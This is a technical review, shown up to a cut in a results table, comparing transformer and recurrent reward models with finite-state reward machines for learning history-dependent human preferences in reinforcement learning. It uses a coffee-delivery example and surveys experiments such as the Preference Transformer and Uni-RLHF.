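# Neural Sequence Reward Models and Finite Automata for Learning History-Dependent Human Preferences

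## Rewards that depend on history, and two ways to represent them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. For many tasks, it is hard to write code that decides what earns a reward. A common solution is to show people pairs of short recordings of the agent's behaviour, ask which one is better, and fit a function, called a reward model, to their answers. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores.

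Most reward models score each moment by itself, but people often judge by the order of events. For example, someone who wants coffee brought to an office needs the agent to visit the coffee machine and then the office. An agent that visits them in the reverse order has been to the same places but hasn't delivered the coffee. To learn a preference like this, a reward model needs some memory of what has already happened. Researchers have built that memory in two main ways. A neural sequence reward model processes the history with a transformer or a recurrent network. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine whose states record progress through the task.

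### Markovian and non-Markovian rewards

Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process: a set S of states, a set A of actions, and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and a segment is a stretch of it that a judge gets to see. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward in its most general form, as a function R of the whole trajectory so far. The reward is Markovian if only the last step matters. That is, for any two earlier histories ζ and ζ′, followed by the same action a from the same state s into the same next state s′,

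R(ζ · (s, a) s′) = R(ζ′ · (s, a) s′).

If the equation fails for some pair of histories, the reward is non-Markovian.

In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove studied rewards that depend on history. In one example, an agent should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it beforehand, perhaps within the last k steps. They pointed out that the standard methods for computing a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) mostly rely on Bellman's dynamic programming principle, which doesn't apply when the reward depends on the path. Listing a separate reward for every history is also impossible, because there are infinitely many histories.

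A Markovian reward cannot always stand in for one that depends on history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treated a task as a partial ordering over trajectories, the kind of information that comparisons supply, and proved that Markovian rewards cannot reproduce some of these orderings. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a Markovian reward when one exists and detects when none does. However, they did not recommend learning arbitrary functions of history, because the number of possible histories grows so rapidly with their length. That concern seems right, and it is why the form of the memory matters so much.

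### Learning a reward from comparisons

The standard recipe comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks one, calls them equally good, or says that they can't be compared (in which case the pair is thrown away). A neural network r̂ gives every step a score, and the scores of a segment σ add up to a total R̂(σ). The Bradley–Terry model then links totals to choices:

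P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp R̂(σ¹) / [exp R̂(σ¹) + exp R̂(σ²)]

Here σ¹ ≻ σ² means that the person prefers the first segment. Dividing through by the numerator shows that the probability is a logistic function of the difference R̂(σ¹) − R̂(σ²), much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Training picks the r̂ that minimises the cross-entropy loss over all recorded comparisons:

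loss = − Σ [ μ(1) log P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ(2) log P(σ² ≻ σ¹) ]

The weight μ is 1 for the chosen segment and 0 for the other, or ½ for each if they tie. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the segments people chose.

According to a footnote in the same paper, the formula has no discounting, so it could be read as a model of a judge who doesn't care when things happen within a segment. Ignoring timing may be harmless for a simulated robot learning to walk, but it is a serious problem in the coffee example.

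### Same places, opposite order

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use a grid-shaped office building in which the agent must deliver coffee without breaking the decorations. A much smaller version is enough here. There is one hallway cell, with a coffee machine to the west, an office to the east and a plant to the north. The agent must fetch coffee and then reach the office without touching the plant. Take two segments:

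- Segment A: hallway, coffee machine, hallway, office, hallway.
- Segment B: hallway, office, hallway, coffee machine, hallway.

Anyone who wants coffee will prefer A. But each segment visits the hallway three times and the other two cells once, so any reward r on single cells gives both segments the same total, 3r(hallway) + r(coffee machine) + r(office). The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts a 50% preference. Scoring the actions as well doesn't help, because A and B contain the same four moves in a different order. Even if everyone picks A, the loss on this pair is at least log 2, about 0.69, and more feedback can't lower it because the model can't represent a preference for A.

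Now suppose the reward depends on history, with 1 for arriving at the office with coffee and 0 for everything else. A totals 1 and B totals 0, so the predicted preference for A is e / (e + 1), or about 73%, and the loss falls to about 0.31. The 73% depends on the size of the reward, and a reward of 3 would give 95%. If judges always agree, training keeps pushing the totals apart. Christiano and colleagues limit this in part by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the 73% becomes 71%, and no prediction can rise above 95%.

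There are two simpler fixes to try before giving the reward model a proper memory. The first is discounting, which breaks the tie by counting each later step a little less. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total for A minus the total for B is (γ − γ³) × (r(coffee machine) − r(office)). A model that ranks A above B must therefore assign a higher reward to the coffee machine than to the office, which is backwards for a delivery task. The second fix is to show the model a short window of recent steps, as Christiano and colleagues did with the last four observations in Atari games. A window of three cells would solve the toy problem, but it would fail in any building where the walk from the coffee machine to the office is longer than the window.

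### The same task as a reward machine

The University of Toronto's *Reward Machines* page traces reward machines to a 2018 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. A reward machine takes events as input, not cells or camera images. A labelling function L maps each step (s, a, s′) to the set of events that occur in it. Here the events are "coffee", "office" and "plant", each true when the agent arrives at the corresponding cell, and a step into the hallway maps to the empty set. The machine has a finite set U of states, a starting state u₀, a transition function δᵤ that gives the next state, and a reward function δᵣ. Each entry below gives the next state and then the reward.

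| Machine state | no event | coffee | office | plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet | u₀, 0 | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 | u₂, 0 |
| u₁: carrying coffee | u₁, 0 | u₁, 0 | u₂, 1 | u₂, 0 |
| u₂: finished | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 |

The table has a single 1 in it, for reaching the office in state u₁. Toro Icarte and colleagues end the episode at that point. In this version the machine stays in u₂ and pays nothing more, so that both segments can run to the same length:

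| | Events read | Machine states | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | coffee, none, office, none | u₀, u₁, u₁, u₂, u₂ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Segment B | office, none, coffee, none | u₀, u₀, u₀, u₁, u₁ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

These totals go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and give the 73% from before.

Both runs start in u₀, which assumes that the agent had no coffee when the segment began. That assumption may be false for a segment cut from the middle of an episode. If both runs start in u₁ instead, each segment contains one delivery, so the prediction drops back to 50%. A judge who sees only the segment also doesn't know whether the agent had coffee at the start.

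Labels are designed to leave out detail. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, give the example of an agent that must patrol four rooms in order, where all the cells in a room share one label. On a walk labelled A, A, A, B, C, the machine changes state at the first A, at B and at C, and the repeated A's have no effect. Ignoring the agent's path within a room keeps the machine small, but it also means the machine cannot represent a preference about that path.

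Automata theory distinguishes Mealy machines, whose output depends on the current state and the symbol just read, from Moore machines, whose output depends only on the current state. The table for the coffee task describes a Mealy machine. To rewrite it as a Moore machine, one adds a state "just delivered" with output 1, which leads to "finished" with output 0. Without the extra state, the machine would output 1 again at every later step. Converting a Moore machine to a Mealy machine is easier, because one only has to copy each state's output onto the transitions that lead to it. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the version with plain numbers on its transitions a "simple" reward machine. In their general version, each state outputs a reward function over environment steps, which makes it a Moore machine.

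Definitions still vary a little. *RM-VLM* (2026) attaches the reward to the pair of machine states before and after a step, and has separate end states for success and failure. The coffee task would need both end states, since a delivery and a broken plant each lead out of u₁ and only the delivery earns a reward.

### Making the reward Markovian again

Suppose that the agent steps from the hallway into the office. The cells alone don't determine whether this earns 1 or 0. The cell together with the machine state does: from (hallway, u₁) the step earns 1, and from (hallway, u₀) it earns 0. So the trick is to treat the pair (s, u) as the state. Toro Icarte and colleagues define the resulting product process as follows:

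p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

r′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

The environment behaves as it did before, the machine updates at each step, and the reward depends only on the current pair of environment and machine states and the step taken from it. The pairs therefore form an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard algorithms work on it and keep any guarantees they had. The state space is larger, though. For example, four cells and three machine states make twelve pairs. Bacchus and colleagues had used much the same approach, attaching to each state a logical formula that summarised the relevant past.

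A visible machine also lets the learning algorithm learn more from each step. When the agent walks into the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but the algorithm can look up in the table what the same step would have earned from u₁ and learn from that imagined delivery as well. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that this speeds up learning considerably. It reduces how much the agent has to practice in the environment, which is separate from the number of questions that people have to answer.

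### The same memory in a neural network

A recurrent network also carries a state forward. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, write its update as hₜ = R(xₜ, hₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the current input, h is a vector of numbers and R here stands for the network. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, build a reward model on this pattern:

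total reward = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), with hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The vector h plays the same role as the reward machine's state u, and the learned function δ plays the same role as its transition table. The product construction also carries over. Early and colleagues give the agent the environment state together with h, which makes the learned reward Markovian for the agent. Unlike u, h can take a practically endless range of values, and the model learns it from raw states and actions without anyone defining "coffee" as an event. No single coordinate of h is guaranteed to mean "carrying coffee". Early and colleagues also suggest that h may represent something in the judge, such as a mood caused by earlier events.

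A transformer keeps the earlier steps available instead of maintaining a running state, and at each new step it computes a weighted combination of them, called attention. In *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), the score at step t depends on all the states and actions from the start of the segment up to t, and the Bradley–Terry formula applies to a sum of these scores, weighted by importance. When the agent reaches the office, the network can attend directly to the step at the coffee machine. Its memory reaches exactly as far back as its input. While training the agent, Kim and colleagues feed in a fixed number of past steps, so the network can't take account of a coffee fetched before them. Early and colleagues decided against transformers because transformers have no counterpart of h, and so no compact summary to pair with the environment state.

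### What a finite machine cannot hold

A reward machine with ten states can't distinguish all eleven histories containing from zero to ten coffee orders. At least two of them must end in the same state, and from there the machine gives the same rewards for the same later events. It therefore can't reward an agent for delivering exactly as many cups as people ordered, whatever the number. Adding states raises the limit but doesn't remove it. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine can distinguish only histories that regular expressions can distinguish, which rules out counting how often the agent has visited a state.

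*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds memory in the form of counters. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack, a pile of symbols of which the machine can read only the top one. A stack is enough for a task in which an agent must find a treasure in a maze and retrace its exact route to the exit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) allows variables as well. The added memory makes learning harder, because the agent has to learn over every combination of environment state and memory contents. A fixed upper limit on the count is probably no great loss for many everyday tasks.

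Some neural networks have the same limit. Weiss and colleagues showed that, with the finite numerical precision of real computers, the LSTM (a common recurrent network) can count without a fixed bound, while the closely related GRU remains a finite-state device. They trained both to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to about n = 256, then began to make errors. The GRU accepted strings with one extra b once n exceeded 38, well within its training range.

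Noise is a separate difficulty, because an ordinary reward machine outputs exact numbers. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, point out that when the observed rewards are noisy, a method that must match them exactly finds either no machine or an enormous one that has memorised the noise. Their paper is about noisy rewards, but people who compare clips also contradict themselves, so an algorithm that looks for a machine consistent with every answer will presumably have a similar problem. The Bradley–Terry model allows for some wrong answers.

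### Four questions for choosing between them

In theory, the two approaches do the same job, so the choice between them depends on practical matters. No experiment seems to have given both kinds of model the same human comparisons, so any conclusion about which is better has to rely on separate studies with different tasks and judges.

- How much feedback does the model need? A yes-or-no comparison, a score for a whole trajectory and a correction to a proposed machine cost people different amounts of effort, so a bare count of answers can mislead.
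- Does it stay correct on sequences longer than those in training? The coffee machine's u₁ means "carrying coffee" after five steps or five thousand. A network may or may not have learned anything so stable, and a machine learned from short examples may have the wrong transitions.
- Can a person check it? Anyone can read a table with three rows, though perhaps not one with three hundred. Xu and colleagues add that two machines can agree on every event sequence the environment allows and still differ on others, so a strange-looking entry may have no effect at all.
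- What does somebody have to know beforehand? Corazza and colleagues describe labels as knowledge that the user provides. Whoever wrote the coffee machine's labelling function had already decided that coffee, offices and plants matter and that nothing else does, and any error in detecting those events feeds into the reward. A neural sequence model can start from raw states and actions, and has to find out from the comparisons alone that the coffee mattered.

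## A transformer trained on human comparisons: the Preference Transformer

Kim and colleagues designed the Preference Transformer to avoid two assumptions of standard reward models. The first is that rewards are Markovian. Judges watch a clip from beginning to end, so an early event can change how they rate a later one. The second is that every step counts equally towards the total. Kim and colleagues question this by citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how sensitive people are to remarkable moments. A robot that walks well for three seconds but falls over once may lose the comparison because of the fall. The Preference Transformer therefore changes both the reward at each step and the way the rewards add up.

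### From a segment to a score

The building block of a transformer is self-attention, which *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) explains as follows. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each input. Multiplying one input's query by another input's key gives a score for how relevant the second input is to the first. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Causal attention sets the weights on later inputs to zero, while bidirectional attention uses the whole sequence.

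The Preference Transformer has one layer of each kind. For a segment of H steps, the calculation goes like this:

1. The network converts the H states and H actions into 2H vectors and adds a code for each one's position in time.
2. A causal transformer produces a vector xₜ for each step t. It depends only on steps 1 to t.
3. A second layer computes a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a single number r̂ₜ from each xₜ. The number r̂ₜ plays the part of the value in this layer, and it is also the reward at step t. Because xₜ depends on the history, r̂ₜ does too.
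4. This second layer is bidirectional. The importance weight of step t is the average attention that it gets from all H queries:

wₜ = (1/H) Σᵢ [ exp(qᵢ · kₜ) / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) ]

5. The score of the segment is S(σ) = Σ wₜ r̂ₜ, which takes the place of the plain total R̂(σ) in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before. If the rewards ignored history and every weight were 1, the formula would be the standard one. The network's weights for a segment actually add up to 1, so S is a weighted average of the rewards. When all segments have the same length, this normalisation only changes the scale of S, which the network can offset by learning larger rewards.

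### The coffee example in numbers

In segment A the agent visited the coffee machine before the office, and in segment B after it. We treat each cell as one step, so H = 5, and leave out the actions. The numbers below are invented to show how the network could score A higher than B.

In segment A, the agent reaches the office at step 4. Suppose the query for this step scores 3 against the key of the coffee-machine step and 0 against the others. Causal attention covers four steps, so the coffee-machine step gets a weight of e³ / (e³ + 3), or about 0.87, and x₄ strongly reflects that step. In segment B, the agent reaches the office at step 2, when the only inputs are a hallway and an office, so x₂ contains no information about coffee. The network can therefore assign a reward of 3 to the office step in A and 0 to the office step in B. All other steps earn 0 in this example.

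Suppose that in the second layer, the office step in A has a score of 2 for all five queries and the other four steps have a score of 0. The office step's weight is then e² / (e² + 4), or about 0.65.

| Segment A | hallway | coffee machine | hallway | office | hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r̂ₜ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight wₜ | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.95 | 0 |

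So S(A) is 1.95 and S(B) is 0, and the predicted preference for A is about 88%. With equal weights of 0.2, S(A) would be 0.6 and the prediction would be 65%. Unequal weights let a single decisive event dominate the score. A Markovian reward model would predict 50%.

### The agent gets the rewards without the weights

To train the agent, Kim and colleagues feed the network the most recent H steps, take r̂ₜ as the reward and ignore the weights. The agent therefore maximises the unweighted rewards, although the network was trained by fitting the weighted score S to people's choices.

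The network can predict preferences well even when its rewards don't reflect them. Suppose it gives a reward of 3 for any arrival at the office, with or without coffee, and uses the weights to keep track of the order. The office step gets a weight of 0.65 in A, as before, but only 0.03 in B. Then S(A) is 1.95, S(B) is 0.10, and the predicted preference for A is 86%, almost as good as the first solution. But r̂ now adds up to 3 in both segments, so the agent gets the same reward for arriving without coffee. The loss does not rule this out. It may rarely happen in practice, since the agents in the experiments did learn sensible behaviour. However, none of the experiments removes only the weights, so it is hard to say how much they help.

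The agent also lacks memory. Kim and colleagues kept the policy Markovian, meaning that it chooses an action from the current state only. In the toy building, the agent has to turn west the first time it stands in the hallway and east the second time. A fixed rule that depends only on the current cell can't do that, however good the reward is. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, call pairing a history-dependent reward with a Markovian learner theoretically inconsistent. Early and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the agent their recurrent network's memory along with the environment state.

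As a partial fix, Kim and colleagues gave the policy the previous step's predicted reward as an extra input, but the average score fell from 49 to 38 on their maze tasks and from 84 to 77 on their walking and hopping tasks. They suspect the cause was the learning algorithm's settings, which its designers had tuned for Markovian problems. A single number also gives the policy very little memory. In the coffee example, the previous reward is 0 in the hallway whether or not the agent has coffee.

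### The 2023 experiments

Kim and colleagues tested the model on twelve datasets of recorded behaviour from two public collections, D4RL and Robomimic. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a medium or large maze. Hopper and Walker2d are simulated robots that should move forward without wasting energy. In the Robomimic tasks, a robot arm has to lift a cube or move a can to a bin. In each case, the reward model assigned rewards to the recorded steps, and the Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) algorithm trained an agent on this labelled data without further practice in the environment.

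One baseline was a Markovian reward model built from an ordinary feed-forward network. The other was a recurrent model, an LSTM based on the design of Early and colleagues. Both give every step equal weight. The scores below are averages over four datasets and eight training runs. In the first two rows, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. The last row gives success rates in per cent.

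| Tasks | Human comparisons per dataset | Trained on the task's own reward | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 100 (medium maze) or 1,000 (large maze) | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | 500 (mixed recordings) or 100 (half expert) | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 100 (one skilled operator) or 500 (six operators) | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

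The Preference Transformer had the best score of the three learned rewards on nine of the twelve datasets. Results varied a lot between runs, though. On one Hopper dataset, its mean score was 69 with a standard deviation of 34.

The authors judged the clips themselves. Each clip lasted 100 steps, or three seconds, and they could call a pair equal. Under their written instructions, for example, they were to mark down an ant that had flipped onto its back, even if it was closer to the goal. According to the paper, labelling took at most ten minutes per task, except for the large mazes and the half-expert recordings, which took one to two hours. But five hundred comparisons in ten minutes would leave 1.2 seconds for each pair of three-second clips, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

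A second set of experiments replaced the human judges with a script that preferred whichever segment earned more of the task's own reward, so the preferences were Markovian by construction. On Hopper and Walker2d, the Markovian model then scored 79.6 and the Preference Transformer 80.1, nearly closing the earlier gap. This fits the idea that human judgements, unlike the script's, depend on history. On AntMaze, however, the gap remained, at 26.3 against 50.0, even though explaining the script's choices can't have required memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that historical information leads to a better-shaped reward, which is easier to learn from. If so, the Preference Transformer's large lead on AntMaze is weak evidence that human preferences depend on history.

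A separate task, in which Hopper had to do two backflips in a single jump, most clearly needs memory. Since the robot passes through similar positions in each flip, the reward has to depend on how many rotations it has completed. An agent trained with the Preference Transformer's reward learned the double backflip from 300 human comparisons, collected in three rounds of 100, while an agent trained with a Markovian reward failed.

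### Simpler models catch up

Later work made the Preference Transformer's advantage look smaller. Hejna and Sadigh trained their own Markovian reward model on the human comparisons that Kim and colleagues had collected for Hopper, Walker2d and the robot arm. They tuned it carefully and added random sub-sections of the clips as extra training data. On one Hopper dataset, it scored 70, compared with the 12 that Kim and colleagues had reported for their Markovian model. Across all eight datasets, it averaged about 84, compared with 79 for the Preference Transformer, and scored higher on five.

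Their main proposal goes further and removes the reward network altogether. It trains a function Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The immediate reward is then whatever is left after subtracting the value of the next state:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the expected future reward from the next state, and γ is the discount factor. Hejna and Sadigh put this r into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit Q directly to the comparisons. Their method also beat the Preference Transformer's published scores on five of the eight datasets, with less than a tenth of the parameters. The comparison is a little unfair because the Preference Transformer wasn't retuned in the same way, and it left out AntMaze, where the transformer had its biggest lead.

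*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), a larger test, did include AntMaze. About 100 paid workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning provided the comparisons after reading instructions and five worked examples. The benchmark tests two reward models, a Markovian network and a transformer modelled on that of Kim and colleagues, each with three algorithms for training the agent. Adroit, the third group of tasks, uses a simulated robot hand. Each table cell gives the Markovian average first and the transformer average second.

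| Algorithm | Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah | AntMaze | Adroit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.3 / 69.1 | 55.9 / 56.1 | 49.3 / 54.1 |
| CQL | 50.1 / 55.7 | 37.1 / 50.1 | 40.2 / 42.2 |
| TD3BC | 51.9 / 71.8 | 23.8 / 25.4 | 1.8 / 5.6 |

The transformer is ahead in eight of the nine cells, and the paper concludes that it is more stable and better on average. But with IQL, the algorithm that Kim and colleagues used, its AntMaze lead disappears on the four mazes that both studies tested, where the Markovian model averages 51.7 and the transformer 51.1. The transformer loses the remaining cell because of one dataset, "hopper-medium-replay", where it scored 23 and the Markovian model 87. Without that dataset, it would lead the cell by about three points. In the 2023 experiments, the scores on the same dataset were almost reversed, with 85 for the transformer and 12 for the Markovian model. Since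 scores on one dataset can differ so widely between studies, small differences in the averages don't mean much.

The most likely explanation for these near-ties is that most of the tasks need little memory. A simulated walker's state includes its position and speed, which cover much of what a judge cares about. By contrast, tuning would not help a Markovian model on the coffee task, which requires memory. The final scores may also be a poor measure of the reward model. In the Uni-RLHF results, agents trained on a learned reward sometimes beat agents trained on the task's true reward. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a new dataset to make the effect of the estimated reward visible.

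A later model, *PrefMMT* (2024), processes states and actions in separate streams before combining them. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the transformer baseline and works with crowdsourced comparisons in which judges disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. Its model blends the rewards of four sub-networks, in proportions that depend on the segment. It had the best average in each of three groups of tasks, though no method won on every task. The paper also reports that Markovian models plateau on recordings of mixed quality, and explains that a burst of speed may look good but lead to a fall. A reward computed only from past steps also can't penalise the burst for causing a later fall. It can only penalise the fall once it happens.

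Noisy answers matter because there are so few answers to learn from. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PEARL*, point out that the Preference Transformer and the method of Hejna and Sadigh both still need hundreds of human labels, and that reversing one label reverses the direction in which training pushes that pair's scores. Their model learns both a mean and an uncertainty for each reward. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, report learning more from each comparison than earlier offline methods by first training on unlabeled recordings.

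Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, use the Preference Transformer to teach a robot to move through crowds, but with labels from a fixed set of rules instead of people. The rules rank a segment without a collision above one with a collision and break ties by progress towards the goal. *PrefO2O* (2026) still uses a Markovian reward, which scores each state-action pair separately and adds up the scores.

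### What the attention weights pick out

Kim and colleagues plotted the importance weights for two AntMaze segments, one successful and one failed. The weights spiked when the ant turned right towards the goal in the successful segment and when it flipped over in the failed one. The learned reward instead rose as the ant approached the goal and stayed low while the ant struggled in a corner. The paper's accompanying videos show similar patterns.

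This is useful as a quick check. Weights that spiked at random moments, or on something irrelevant in the scene, would have been a reason to distrust the model. But a few plots don't show how often the spikes coincide with events people care about, and the paper doesn't measure this across the whole dataset.

Even a perfect set of spikes would show less than a readable rule. In the coffee example, the office step has a weight of 0.65 and the coffee-machine step has 0.09, the same as an empty hallway. Someone who saw only the weights might conclude that the coffee machine was irrelevant, although the preference depends on it. The link between coffee and office is in the first attention layer, which the importance weights don't show. The plots also don't show what would happen in new cases. A reader can look up in the reward machine's table what happens if the agent touches the plant after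 fetching the coffee, but would have to run the Preference Transformer on such a trajectory to find out, and the answer would hold only for that trajectory.

The meaning of an attention weight also depends on what the network was trained to do. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) takes importance weights from a transformer trained to predict the next state, without preference data. Those weights measure what helps to predict the environment, which may differ from what a judge cares about. Another difficulty with the Preference Transformer is that the agent never receives the weights. In the bad solution described earlier, the weights would correctly be highest on the delivery, but the agent would still earn 3 for arriving without coffee.

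### Nothing before the window counts

The reward at step t depends only on the last H steps, and Kim and colleagues set H to 100 in all their experiments. Suppose the agent fetches coffee at step 20 and reaches the office at step 150. The network's input then covers steps 51 to 150, so it leaves out the step where the agent fetched the coffee. An agent that never went to the coffee machine but behaved identically from step 51 onwards would get the same reward, whereas a reward machine would distinguish the two agents.

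Reward models for language models are also transformers, but they usually take the whole text as input. Developers typically fit them to comparisons of outputs with the same Bradley–Terry model, as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes. The reward model scores a query and its response together, as in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), so a sentence at the beginning can affect the score if the text fits in the model's input. A robot's episode, by contrast, may be much longer than its reward model's window.

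A longer window would extend the model's memory but require much more computation. At 100 steps per three seconds, one minute of memory would take 2,000 steps. Attention compares every input with every other, so the number of pairs would grow from 40,000 to 16 million. People would also have to watch minute-long clips. Hejna and Sadigh note that longer segments can provide more information per label but may make the labels noisier. *PrefMoE*, published three years after the Preference Transformer, uses 200-step clips and still computes the reward from a sliding window.

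Agarwal and colleagues describe Transformer-XL, a transformer that carries information from one segment to the next by reusing its internal state from the previous segment. This would keep information about the coffee available for longer, but the network would still have to learn from the training data that the coffee matters. If the judges compare only three-second clips, and the walk to the office takes a minute, no clip in that data shows both the coffee machine and the delivery.

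## Recurrent reward models trained on whole-trajectory labels

The LSTM reward model that Early and colleagues published a year before the Preference Transformer avoids the latter's memory limits, because it updates its hidden state h from the first step of the episode onwards and passes h to the agent. The judge gives each whole trajectory one number instead of choosing between two clips.

### One label, many unknown rewards

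Multiple instance learning is a branch of machine learning for data that comes in labelled groups. A group is called a bag and its members are called instances. The learner knows the label of each bag but not the labels of the instances. For example, a tissue slide may have the label "cancer" although nobody has marked the cells responsible. Early and colleagues noticed that reward learning can have the same structure. The trajectory is an ordered bag, its steps are the instances, and the bag's label is the return G, the sum of all the rewards. Training looks for a reward function R, a memory update δ and a starting memory h₀ that minimise the squared error over all labelled trajectories ξ:

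Σ [ G(ξ) − Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁) ]²

In the coffee example, segment A has the label 1 and segment B has the label 0. The network has to learn from many such labels that the 1 belongs to the office step, and only when the agent has already fetched coffee.

A return contains more information than a comparison. The labels 1 and 0 show that A is better and by how much, and they put both segments on the same scale as every other trajectory. But people find it easier to compare two things, or to call something good or bad, than to give an exact number. In these experiments every label came from a known reward function, called an oracle, so nobody had to give one. Human judgements came only later, when Kim and colleagues trained their LSTM baseline on comparisons.

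The hidden state can also represent a judge's biases. Early and colleagues give the example of customers who rate holidays by the best moment and the ending. An agent trained on an accurate model of these ratings might plan one spectacular day, a pleasant last day and little in between. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should satisfy the bias or correct for it.

### Where the memory enters

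The paper compares four networks. Each has a feature extractor, which turns a state and action into a vector, and a head, which outputs a number.

- **Instance Space NN.** The head scores each step's vector separately, and the scores add up to the return. This is an ordinary Markovian reward model.
- **Embedding Space LSTM.** The LSTM reads the whole trajectory, and the head turns its final hidden state into a return. To recover rewards afterwards, one applies the head to the hidden state after every step, which gives a partial return gₜ, and calculates rₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁.
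- **Instance Space LSTM.** The head turns the hidden state after each step directly into a reward. The rewards add up to the return, so training adjusts them directly.
- **CSC Instance Space LSTM.** This works in the same way, except that the head also receives the current step's vector through a "concatenated skip connection". The hidden state then only has to store what happened earlier.

The subtraction in the Embedding Space LSTM can produce badly wrong rewards even when the total return is correct. Suppose that its partial returns for the five cells of segment A are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, which is correct. But partial returns of 0, 5, −2, 1 and 1 end at the same total and give rewards of 0, 5, −7, 3 and 0. The training loss depends only on the final value, so it doesn't penalize these errors. In four of the five tasks below, every trajectory had exactly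 100 steps, so the network was never trained to predict the return after 10 or 50 steps.

*RED* (2024) uses the same subtraction for language models, scoring a response up to each token and taking the differences between consecutive scores as rewards. The paper argues that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged and that even an imperfect division of the reward can lead to good results. In the experiments by Early and colleagues, however, a poor division made learning much harder.

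### Five tasks with a known answer

In the first four tasks, an agent moves around a square and the reward model receives only the agent's position and action. The fifth is a modified Lunar Lander, a standard simulation of landing a spacecraft. The last column, calculated from the task definitions, gives the number of states a reward machine would need if each state could output a reward function over raw steps.

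| Task | What earns a reward | Hidden information | Machine states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Each step in the treasure zone: −1 for the first 50 steps of the episode, +1 afterwards | Time | 51 |
| Moving | +1 for each step in a treasure zone that slides left and right | Zone's position and direction | 80 |
| Key | +1 for each step in the treasure zone after visiting the key zone | Whether the agent has the key | 2 |
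| Charger | The current charge, from 0 to 1, for each step in the treasure zone; the charge grows by 0.02 per step in a charging zone | Charge | 51 |
| Lunar Lander | Resting on the pad for 50 steps, then taking off and hovering | Steps spent on the pad | 51 |

Early and colleagues collected 5,000 trajectories of random movement for each of the first four tasks. Random control would rarely land the spacecraft in Lunar Lander, so for that task they used 9,762 trajectories from agents trained on the true reward.

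They also filtered the trajectories to get a good mix of outcomes. In the Key dataset, a quarter of the trajectories never reach the key, a quarter reach the key but not the treasure afterwards, and half reach both in the right order. The filter used the true hidden information, which would not be available with a human judge, so the figure of 5,000 probably understates how many trajectories a person would have to look at. The reward model's hidden state had two numbers because the researchers knew in advance that two were enough.

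Each cell below gives the mean squared error of the return, then of the reward at each step. For Lunar Lander, returns are divided by 100 and reward errors are in units of 0.00001.

| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance Space NN | 130.8 / 0.217 | 22.2 / 0.068 | 7.76 / 0.011 | 7.78 / 0.025 | 2.30 / 7.5 |
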